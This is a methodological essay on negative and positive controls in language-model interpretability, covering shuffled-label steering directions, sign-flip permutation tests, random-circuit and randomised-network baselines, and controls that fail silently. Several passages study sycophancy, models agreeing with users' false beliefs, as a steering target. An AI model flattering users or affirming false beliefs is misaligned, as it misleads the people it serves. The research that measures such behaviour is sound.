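The study divided its 2,116 questions into three sets before running any model. It set aside 202 for developing the method and choosing a layer, 298 for a trial run, and 1,616 for testing, then sampled 200 to 500 of the test questions for each model. It chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, without checking whether interventions worked there. It analysed each test set once, with three seeds for the random parts of the controls.

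The two interventions were erasing, which removes the part of the activation along the direction, and replacing, which sets that part to the value it has under the other cue. The score measures how far the intervention moves the model's prediction for the first word of the explanation. A score of 1 means the intervention moves the prediction as far as rewriting the cue would.

The covariance-matched and shuffled-label controls went through the same steps. To shuffle the labels, the study gave the options new random names in each training question and fitted the directions again. To pass, a result had to meet three conditions in the same run:

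- The 95 per cent confidence interval for the real direction's effect $\theta$ excludes zero.
- The control's effect $\theta_0$ is less than half as large. More exactly, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for $|\theta_0|/|\theta|$ is below 0.50.
- The interval for the control's effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

The largest effect came from Llama-3.2-3B. The fitted directions predicted the differences between cues in new questions with an $R^2$ of 0.95. These are the scores for erasing:

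| Direction | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| Covariance-matched | −0.0010 | −0.0003 | −0.0007 |
| Shuffled-label | 0.0018 | 0.0022 | 0.0017 |

The real direction beat the covariance-matched one in every seed, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. That comparison alone could have suggested a specific effect, but the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The upper bound on this share reached 1.00, above the 0.50 limit. Edit size gave the shuffled direction no advantage, since its edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real ones.

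The paper concludes that a geometry-matched control alone would not have rejected the result. That is true under the usual test of whether the difference is above zero, but under the paper's own 0.50 rule, the comparison with the covariance-matched direction passed in only one of three seeds. The rule uses absolute values, so a control that moves the output the wrong way still counts against the real direction. The real direction also beat the shuffled one in two of the three seeds, so it may have a small effect, but that effect is only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue.

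Of the other two models, Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing had an effect whose interval excluded zero, but it was about 0.01% of the effect a new cue would have, and it failed the 0.50 rule.

One result did pass, in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Replacing scored 0.00047, with an interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075, and met all three conditions against both controls in every seed. However, the edits differed in size, even though all the directions had length 1. The real direction's edits were roughly three times as large as the shuffled direction's and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched direction's, because replacing moves the activation by the part of the cue difference that lies along the direction, and the real direction is fitted to that difference.

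The shuffled direction produced 16 to 23 per cent of the real direction's effect with an edit about 37 per cent as large. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, equal edits would have raised this to roughly 43 to 62 per cent, and the result would probably have failed the paper's criterion. The paper reports both the pass and the difference in edit size, and leaves the criterion unchanged. It also notes that changing the cue changes both the option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer, so even a clean pass would have been ambiguous.

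The same study applied this reasoning to patching. Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the output by 0.194. Activations from a run with the other cue moved it by 0.189, so the effect hardly depended on which cue they carried. The cause was misaligned token positions. After the positions were aligned, the two cues' effects differed by −0.0017, with an interval that included zero.

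### Why shuffled directions can resemble the real one

A shuffled-label direction may move the output because the fitting procedure produces such directions from any labels. But it may also do so because it still contains part of the real direction. Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, and it raised the score for the non-sycophantic answer by an average of 4.23 over 128 test items. They then built 320 control directions of each of three types, all matched on KL divergence:

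| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the real direction | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.338 |
| Real pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.577 |

The third type is the shuffled-label control for a direction that averages paired differences. Swapping the labels within pair $i$ turns its difference $d_i$ into $-d_i$, so the control is

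$$v_{\text{null}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The real direction beat the first two types with an adjusted p-value of 0.009, but only reached 0.016 against the third, when the threshold was 0.01. The test also had a second part, which compared the items that responded worst. The real direction failed this against all three types.

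All four controls that beat the real direction had cosines of 0.80 or more with it, so they were close to being copies. A quarter of the random-sign directions had cosines above 0.5. The reason is that random signs cancel the shared part of the pairs and the rest of the pairs at the same rate. Let $u$ be the real direction at length 1, and $p_i = d_i \cdot u$ the part of each difference that lies along it. The control's component along $u$ then has a standard deviation of $\mathrm{rms}(p_i)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square. The length of the control is about $\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing one by the other gives the typical size of the cosine:

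$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(p_i)}{\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

The $\sqrt{n}$ cancels, so collecting more pairs doesn't solve the problem. In this experiment $A$ was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

Luo and colleagues point out that this overlap leaves the test valid but makes it hard to pass, because some controls contain the effect they are supposed to lack. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 had 73 per cent of the real effect. Failing such a test is therefore weaker evidence against a direction than it looks. They recommend publishing $A$ and the cosines with the result, which requires no further runs of the model.

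I think the same problem affects the cue experiment.

The shuffled direction can still carry cue identity, although the paper treats it as carrying none. It is a weighted sum of real differences between cues, and an $R^2$ of 0.95 means that those differences consist almost entirely of cue information. In Llama-3.2-1B, the shuffled edit is 36 to 39 per cent as large as the real one, which implies a typical cosine of nearly 0.4 between the shuffled direction and the cue difference, compared with about 0.08 for the covariance-matched control. Some of the 61 to 76 per cent in the larger model could therefore be cue information that survived the shuffle. The verdict that a specific effect is "not established" still stands, but the result is poor evidence that the effect has nothing to do with the cue.

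Raj's results seem to contradict these findings, but the difference may come from averaging. Over 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, the real directions had an average effect of 0.124 and the label-shuffled ones 0.001. Raj also shuffled by giving each pair a random sign, which makes $v$ and $-v$ equally likely. If opposite pushes have roughly opposite effects, the average will be near zero even when each shuffled direction has a large effect. Effects could not cancel this way in the cue experiment, because erasing along $-v$ is the same operation as erasing along $v$.

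The spread of the shuffled results is more informative than their average. Raj counted how often the real direction's result exceeded the 97.5th percentile of 20 control directions, which is close to exceeding all 20. It did so in about 96 per cent of cases against random directions of equal length, 84 per cent against random directions matched on KL divergence, and 72.5 per cent against shuffled directions. The figure for shuffled directions was only 53 per cent in Llama 3.1. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because there were so few draws per case, but they fit the pattern Luo and colleagues found.

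### Balanced signs and positive controls

Luo and colleagues ran positive controls in *STEERCHECK* because the paper's negative result would mean little if no direction could pass its test. Directions that push a model to continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Directions for a subtler change, making text less toxic, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

The random-sign control was different in these runs. Within every block of 16 pairs, exactly eight had a plus sign and eight a minus sign. Write each difference as the average plus a remainder, $d_i = \bar{d} + e_i$. Then

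$$\sum_i \epsilon_i d_i = \bar{d}\sum_i \epsilon_i + \sum_i \epsilon_i e_i = \sum_i \epsilon_i e_i$$

because balanced signs add up to zero. The average difference, which is the real direction, cancels exactly. The control can still overlap with the real direction through the remainders, but it can't be a near-copy just because most of the signs happened to agree. It should usually be easier to beat than the control in the sycophancy experiment, so the positive controls don't show that a good direction would have passed there.

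Balancing the signs also weakens the p-value. A permutation test assumes that the real labelling is one of the equally likely arrangements, but the real labelling here is all plus signs, which a balanced set never contains. Luo and colleagues add that none of the three passes survived a sensitivity analysis that allowed the signs to be slightly less than random.

### Reversing a direction

"Sign-flipped control" can refer to three different operations. The simplest is to steer the model along $-v$ instead of $v$. Researchers expect this to produce the opposite effect, so it isn't a negative control in the usual sense. In the sycophancy experiment, the score changed by +4.23 with $v$ and by −3.90 with $-v$.

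Flipping the sign of a steering direction helps to rule out the possibility that steering works by disrupting the model. If it does, steering in either direction should move the score the same way. Raj found this pattern for hallucination when models wrote free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Sycophancy scores moved in opposite directions, as expected, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering.

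But reversal says little about whether the direction is specific. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, the change in any smooth score is approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\, v \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. Replacing $v$ with $-v$ changes the sign for every direction, including random ones. So a small random push with an effect will usually pass a reversal test.

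A reversal test also can't show which property the direction represents. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested two models with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the score for correcting a wrong user in all four cases, but in three of them it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right. These directions seem to make the model disagree with people, which looks like honesty if the test contains only mistaken users.

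### Flipping the signs of paired differences at random

The second operation applies to results instead of directions. Suppose the researchers in the truth experiment build a steering direction and compare it with a shuffled-label direction on five separately collected sets of statements. The real direction changes more answers than the shuffled one in every set, by 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 percentage points.

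If the labels carry no information, the two directions in each pair are interchangeable, so each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The five differences then have $2^5 = 32$ equally likely sign patterns. Only the observed pattern gives an average this high, so the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031, the lowest possible with five pairs. If the last difference had been −1, two patterns would have given an average at least as high, and the p-value would have been 2/32.

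*Permutation tests for experimental data* attributes this test to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It is exact for any distribution that is symmetric around zero when there is no effect. Without symmetry, it can give far too many false positives. For example, if each of the five differences is +1 with a probability of 0.9 and −9 with a probability of 0.1, the true average is zero. But all five will be +1 in 59 per cent of experiments ($0.9^5$), and the test will then give $p = 1/32$.

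Randomisation can guarantee the symmetry. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) compared two ways of writing instructions for a language model in 16 pairs, using a random bit to decide which member of each pair got which format. If the format makes no difference, the random bits alone make all 65,536 assignments equally likely. Interpretability researchers can seldom do this, because they can't randomly assign properties such as whether a statement is true.

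The pairs must also be independent. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* warns against flipping the signs of differences between cross-validation folds, which are repeated splits of one dataset. The folds share training data, so their differences tend to agree, and the test gives too many false positives. The five seeds in the truth experiment have the same weakness because they all use the same 200 held-out statements. If those statements happen to favor the real direction, all five differences will be positive. The example needed five separate sets to avoid this problem.

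The smallest possible p-value doubles if the score ignores sign. *Measurement Equivalence of On-Scalp OPM-MEG and Cryogenic MEG*, which compares two types of brain scanner, flips the signs of displacement vectors and scores each pattern by the length of the average vector. Flipping every sign leaves that length unchanged, so the real result always ties with its mirror image. With five pairs, $p$ therefore can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.063. The minimum also doubles in a two-sided test on ordinary numbers. *Low-cost fine-tuning of SmolVLA with smoothness regularization and chunk-aware auxiliary supervision* used one on ten robot tasks, which give 1,024 patterns and a minimum of 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

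### Inverting every label

The third operation swaps all the labels, so that every true statement is labeled "false" and every false one "true". Unlike shuffling, this keeps the true and false statements in separate groups.

Take a direction that is the difference between two averages, where $\mu_1$ is the mean activation of the true statements and $\mu_0$ that of the false ones:

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

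Inverting the labels swaps the two groups, so the new direction is

$$d' = \mu_0 - \mu_1 = -d$$

It is the same line through activation space, pointing the other way. Any score that ignores the sign is therefore unchanged. The length is the same, since $\|-d\| = \|d\|$. So is the result of ablation. With $\hat{d}$ for the direction at length 1, the part that ablation removes is

$$(h \cdot (-\hat{d}))(-\hat{d}) = (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

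Accuracy doesn't change either. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the two averages, and let the classifier call a statement true when $d \cdot (h - m) > 0$. The inversion leaves $m$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $d$, so every prediction flips. Every label flips too, so the classifier gets the same statements right.

Suppose the probe in the truth experiment gets 156 of the 200 held-out statements right, or 78 per cent. With all the labels inverted, it gets 78 per cent again. A rule that stops the experiment if a control exceeds 55 per cent would stop it because the probe works. If the researchers subtracted the inverted run's accuracy as a baseline, they would always get zero.

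Inverting only the training labels is worse, because the mistake is harder to notice. The probe then gets 44 of the 200 statements right, or 22 per cent, which is well below 55, so the control appears to pass. But that 22 is 100 minus the probe's 78 per cent accuracy on the real labels. The better the probe does on the real labels, the lower its control score, even if it succeeds only because of the length of the statements or copies in the training set.

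## Random circuits and randomised networks as controls

Claims about circuits need another kind of control, because they specify which components produce a behaviour. If researchers say that 20 of a model's attention heads produce a behaviour, they imply that 20 other heads would not. They can check this by comparing the circuit with other subsets of the same network. They can also run the whole analysis on a network that never learned the task, and so has no circuit to find.

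To test a circuit, researchers keep it intact and replace the activations in the rest of the model. For example, the language model GPT-2 small tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. To test a proposed circuit for this behavior, researchers patch every connection outside it with activations from a version of the sentence in which 1901 replaces 1973. The circuit is faithful if the output stays close to the full model's.

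A circuit's faithfulness score means little without the score of a random circuit for comparison, which may not be zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of exam questions.

### Testing a circuit against random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They started from three properties of an ideal circuit: it does the task as well as the full model, the model can't do the task without it, and it has no unnecessary connections. They wrote a strict test for each property:

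- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. They allowed anything from 40 to 60 per cent.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is removed, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one connection from that path, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times.

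They also wrote a more lenient test, which asks whether the circuit is more faithful than 90 per cent of random circuits. They built each random circuit from random walks through the network, from input to output, and added paths until the circuit had a chosen number of connections. Let $F$ be the distance between a circuit's scores and the full model's, so that a lower $F$ means a more faithful circuit. For the candidate $C^*$ and a random circuit $C^r$, the null hypothesis is

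$$H_0:\; P\big(F(C^*) < F(C^r)\big) < 0.9$$

Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and counted how many the candidate circuit beat. If the candidate's true probability of beating a random circuit were exactly 0.9, this count would follow a binomial distribution with 100 trials, giving a 5.8 per cent chance of 95 or more wins and a 2.4 per cent chance of 96 or more. The candidate therefore has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5 per cent level. A circuit that is truly better than 95 per cent of random ones would pass only 44 per cent of the time, so a narrow failure is weak evidence against a circuit.

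### Six published circuits

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from short programs, and these served as positive controls because their correct circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The greater-than circuit completes the sentence about the war, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

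| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs where it outscored the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Same performance |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text calls that circuit minimal, while the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections could be distinguished from useless ones. Neither the greater-than circuit nor the indirect-object circuit was minimal, since about half of the connections in the first and about 20 per cent in the second could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

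The passes also deserve some caution. A circuit passes the equivalence test when the test detects no difference, and the independence test when the test detects no relationship. Both are easier to pass with little data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

Of the four circuits from trained models, the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30 per cent of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent. Random circuits that large are a hard test because they may contain the whole candidate circuit. If the candidate alone does the task, the share of random circuits that match its faithfulness should equal the share that contain it. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit did.

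The results for removal were less clear. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set from the rest of the model. But when the random sets could come from anywhere in the model, removing the docstring circuit was no longer clearly more damaging. Surprisingly, removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing everything, but only when the replacement activations came from an altered prompt, not when they were zero. One possible reason is the spoofing effect described earlier. Replacing everything amounts to running the model on the altered prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit gives the later layers a mixture of activations from two conflicting prompts.

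Later work suggests that the random-circuit test is so easy to pass that it can't distinguish good circuits from mediocre ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 beat every random set. Faithfulness may also be a poor way to rank circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automated search methods on tasks with a known reference circuit, using 30 seeds per task. Among circuits of equal size from the same method, the more faithful one sometimes behaved worse on held-out inputs.

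### Matching size, layer and importance

Random subsets are a fair comparison only if they resemble the circuit in every respect except the claimed one, including size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran 7,561 defensible versions of a circuit analysis and counted how often two versions led to different claims. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones disagreed in 27 per cent of pairs and the random ones in 42 per cent. When all sizes were pooled, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than the random ones, in 73 per cent of pairs against 68 per cent. Random sets of more than 1,000 connections touched all 156 components of the model, so they always led to the same claim, which lowered the pooled rate for random circuits.

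Layers matter too, because some affect the output far more than others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to draw random heads from outside the circuit, matching the number of circuit heads in each layer. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used such a control in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, which studied Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They looked for heads that responded to the number of Bs and Cs in a prompt, then tested these heads on a different task, in which the model read sixteen short reports and judged which of two states had more support. Ablating eight of the heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

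Layer matching works poorly when the chosen heads are concentrated in one influential layer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) drew ten random sets of heads for each of its circuits. When a circuit lay mostly in the first layer, the effects of random heads from that layer varied so much that the paper rejected them as a tight control. Ratios can hide this variation. In the paper's largest contrast, the circuit had 34 times the effect of random heads, but the random heads' average effect was only −0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. Dividing by a number so close to zero gives an unstable ratio. It is more useful to report that the circuit's effect was about 17 points, a little over three standard deviations from the random average.

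A layer may also have too few heads outside the circuit to form a control of equal size. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 heads at once, which in some late layers was more than half of the layer's heads. If the circuit takes 60 per cent of a layer, only 40 per cent remains for the control. The paper filled the gap with the circuit's lowest-ranked heads, so in this example the circuit and the control would share 20 per cent of the layer's heads.

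Even within a layer, some heads matter for almost everything the model does. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that ablating one head of Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating control heads with similarly large activations. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the controls instead had output weights of similar size. Most of the head's apparent importance could therefore come from how strongly it writes to the rest of the network.

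A control matched on importance can overturn a conclusion. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied Mamba models, which carry a compressed memory forward through a text instead of looking back at every earlier word. They identified components that respond to the marker at the start of a text and ablated them while the model tried to retrieve a fact from a 1,024-token passage. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 both went from 30 successes in 30 trials to none. Ablating one random set of the same size left all 30 successes in both models, which seemed to show that the start-of-text components were special.

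Jiang and Zhang then ablated the most active of the remaining components, taking the same number from each layer. Mamba-2 still succeeded every time, but Mamba-1 failed every time. The collapse in Mamba-1 therefore wasn't specific to the start-of-text components, since ablating other highly active ones was just as harmful. Ablating the random set hadn't revealed this, probably because it contained few highly active components.

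General importance also inflates the overlap between circuits. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether models use the same heads when they judge a false statement and when they agree with a user's false belief. Pandey ranked the heads separately for each task and compared the top of the two lists. If the lists were unrelated, the expected overlap between the top $K$ of $N$ heads would be

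$$\frac{K^2}{N}$$

For Gemma-2-2B, with $K=15$ and $N=208$, the overlap expected by chance is about 1.1 heads, and the observed overlap was 13. But some heads rank highly for many tasks, so an overlap above 1.1 is not by itself evidence of a shared mechanism. Pandey therefore repeated the comparison with unrelated tasks, such as sentiment, and found overlaps of four to seven times the chance level. In Gemma-2-2B, a task that didn't involve judging correctness still shared 5 of its top 15 heads. This makes 5 a fairer baseline than 1.1, though the overlap of 13 is well above both.

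### Repeating the search

None of these matched controls accounts for how researchers found the circuit. Researchers usually look at many candidates and keep the best, whereas each random circuit is a single draw. The same problem arises when they pick the best of twelve probe layers.

A simple example shows how much it matters. Suppose someone draws 50 random circuits, keeps the most faithful and submits it to the test by Shi and colleagues. It fails only if at least five of the 100 new random circuits beat it, which means that the best five of all 150 circuits must come from the new 100. The probability of that is

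$$\frac{\binom{100}{5}}{\binom{150}{5}} \approx 0.13$$

So the circuit passes about 87 per cent of the time by luck. A pass correctly shows that the circuit is unusually faithful on those inputs, but gives no evidence that it is more than the best of 50 random draws.

Researchers can address this by choosing every control through the same search. In the example, each of the 100 controls would also be the best of 50 random circuits, so the submitted circuit would no longer have an advantage. They can also test the chosen circuit on data not used in the search, as Li, Khargonekar and Shen did by selecting heads on strings of letters and testing them on written reports. New data removes the benefit of a lucky selection, but a circuit that is important to the model in general could still do well on it, so researchers would still need a matched control. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support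 Causal Claims?* (2026) found that controls on held-out data could distinguish an ablation effect that replicates from arbitrary disruption, but that the effect's specificity to one task could still fail to replicate.

In *What Survives Control Calibration?*, the independent researcher Uyar tested proposals about which algorithm a network implements and where it stores intermediate values. The controls used random locations, mismatched pairs of inputs or an untrained network, and each got the same search, with the same budget, as the real proposals. No proposal passed in any of three settings, including GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task.

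One of the settings was an artificial system where Uyar knew the right answer. When Uyar tested that answer directly, it also failed, because it only tied with the controls. The rule had therefore failed its positive control, so its result on GPT-2 small is weak evidence that the proposals were wrong.

### Networks with random weights

A randomised network has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

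Its opening demonstration used a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. It averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated their main directions of variation, layer by layer, with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level. The demonstration deliberately omitted any correction for multiple comparisons, as in the original salmon study, and the paper says a correction would probably remove these results. But a probe trained on the same activations scored above chance on held-out sentences. This result is harder to dismiss because random layers still produce different activations for "wonderful" and "terrible", so a probe can learn which words go with good reviews.

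The paper's remedy resembles the permutation test for probes, but uses randomised networks instead of shuffled labels. Researchers run the entire method, including any search within it, on many randomised copies of the network. They then compare the copies' scores, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, with the trained network's score.

The paper tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks each:

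| Property | Trained model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer beats guessing | No layer stands out |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Layers beat always choosing the most common tag | Only the middle layers stand out |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Word embeddings alone give an $R^2$ of about 0.45 | The final layers stand out |

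For the place names, the paper randomised the transformer layers but kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Passing these through random layers lowered $R^2$ from about 0.45 to 0.38. The trained layers kept $R^2$ slightly higher than the random layers did, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers add something to the model's representation of location, but most of what the probe detects was already in the embeddings.

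BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result. The trained model's advantage over the randomised ones grew in the later layers, and a better probe or more than 1,000 sentences might have confirmed it. As with shuffles, the number of copies also limits the test. The p-value can't fall below 0.0099 with 100 copies, but correcting for 12 layers requires 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 copies.

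In the truth experiment, a randomised network could reveal the length confound that shuffled labels missed, because its probes are trained on the same statements with their real labels. If the random layers preserve information about length, these probes will also reach about 70 per cent, showing that most of the original 78 per cent accuracy does not depend on the network's training.

Probes on a randomised network can legitimately score well above chance, so this control should serve as a baseline rather than a check to pass. The rule that stops the experiment above 55 per cent would be a mistake here.

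### Randomising part of a network

Researchers can also randomise less than the whole network. *The Dead Salmons* lists several options, most of which cost little because they need no retraining:

- **Random layers with the learned embeddings kept**, as in the place-name test. A trained network that beats this control must owe part of its result to its later layers.
- **One block of layers reinitialised.** This tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.
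- **A partly trained checkpoint**, a copy of the network saved during training. This can separate what the network learns early from what it learns late.
- **A random rotation of the activations.** This preserves all distances and angles but mixes up the individual coordinates, so it suits claims about particular neurons.

A rotation is useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe. If the matrix $Q$ rotates the activation $h$, the probe can rotate its weights $w$ in the same way, and its output doesn't change:

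$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$$

The control would score exactly as well as the real analysis, even if the network represented the property perfectly.

Randomised networks have exposed problems in other methods too. According to *The Dead Salmons*, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction, can still look plausible after the weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set, and researchers then try to label each direction with a concept. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders recovered seemingly interpretable directions even in transformers with random weights. Finding interpretable directions is therefore not enough to show that training put those concepts there. Researchers would need to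 show that the trained network does better than a randomised one under the same procedure.

### When several circuits fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons* itself calls beating a randomised network "a low bar". Training changes a network in many ways, so a result that differs from those of randomised networks may show only that training had some effect. More seriously, several incompatible circuits can each beat every random control. The paper calls this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine which explanation is correct.

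Its appendix gives a minimal example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals $X$. Ablating $B$ by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output, so the circuit containing only $A$ is perfectly faithful. So are the circuit containing only $B$ and the circuit containing both. Comparison with a random circuit can rule out only the empty circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it excludes the circuit with both components, which is the only complete description.

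A different experiment can rule out both the circuit containing only $A$ and the one containing only $B$. If researchers force $A$ to be 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input is. The circuit containing only $B$ still outputs $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. Forcing $B$ to be 1 rules out the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way.

Jiang and Zhang looked for this problem in Mamba-2. They selected one set of heads, $A$, that responded specifically to the start-of-text marker, and another, $B$, that had the highest activation there. In the larger model each set had 254 heads, and the two sets shared only 13. The table shows, in nats, how much more the model's loss rose when each set was ablated than when random sets of the same size were. A rise of one nat means that the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times less probability.

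| Model and predicted tokens | All of $A$ | All of $B$ | Heads only in $A$ | Heads only in $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets beat the random controls in every row, so a researcher who had found either one could have presented it as the circuit. But the last two columns only partly support the idea of two separate circuits doing the same job, because the bottom row is the only one where the unshared heads of both sets do more damage than random heads. For the start of a text in the larger model, the effect of $B$ seems to come almost entirely from the 13 heads it shares with $A$.

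For any circuit found with a single method, Jiang and Zhang recommend finding a second set of heads by a different method, then ablating the heads that belong to only one of the two sets. This takes two extra ablation runs. It can show that a circuit isn't unique, but not that it is, because a third method might find another set. Researchers also don't usually know in advance which interventions would separate the pathways in a large network, as forcing $A$ to 1 did in the small one. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report all the circuits that fit, instead of choosing one, when the evidence can't separate them.

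## How a control can fail without showing it

A control is also a measurement, and it relies on the same activations and much of the same code as the main result. When it breaks, it usually still returns a plausible number. Three of the six failures that Reblitz-Richardson documents happened in the controls and checks.

They come from research on what chat models respond to when they refuse a request. One question was whether the refusal direction has anything to do with morality. Reblitz-Richardson computed three moral directions, each from a different dataset, by subtracting the average activation on neutral texts from the average on moral ones. Together they span a three-dimensional moral subspace. The projection of another direction $d$ onto this subspace is

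$$\|V^\top d\|$$

where $d$ has length 1 and the columns of $V$ are three perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. The projection is 1 if $d$ lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used two controls to interpret the refusal direction's projection of 0.14 in the language model OLMo-3-7B. The negative control was a set of random directions with the same covariance as the activations, and 95 per cent of them had projections below 0.26. The positive control projected each moral direction onto the span of the other two, which gave 0.52 to 0.64. The refusal direction therefore looks no more moral than a random one, and the positive control makes this result informative because it shows that a moral direction would have had a higher projection.

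### A null that no direction can beat

On Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile of the same null was 0.92. The test requires a direction to exceed that percentile by 0.05, so only a projection above 0.97 would pass. Even OLMo-3's moral directions, at 0.52 to 0.64, are well below that threshold.

The cause is that a single one of Qwen's activation coordinates holds 59 per cent of the variance. In OLMo-3, the largest share is 1.4 per cent. Reblitz-Richardson measures this kind of concentration with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

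$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of several perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix). Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. If one variance is 100 and the other nine are each 1, the ratio falls to 1.19.

OLMo-3 had a ratio of 43 and Qwen had 1.0, so nearly all the variation in Qwen lay along one line. A single coordinate with 59 per cent of the variance can't produce a ratio that low by itself, so other coordinates probably vary with it, unless the two figures come from different samples. The null's random directions follow the same pattern of variation as the activations, so nearly all of them point along this line too. The moral subspace has a large component along the line, so almost any random direction projects strongly onto the subspace. The same problem makes real directions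 look alike, and two moral directions that should have been distinct in Qwen had a cosine of 0.90.

The repair is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the directions and the null. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama-3.1-8B, which had a similar problem. Reblitz-Richardson also applied the repair to OLMo-3, where nothing was wrong, and checked that it left the conclusion unchanged.

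A second repair removes every coordinate that holds more than 5 per cent of the variance. On one test of the refusal direction, the two repairs led to opposite conclusions:

| Repair | Refusal direction | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Remove the dominant coordinates | 0.21 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

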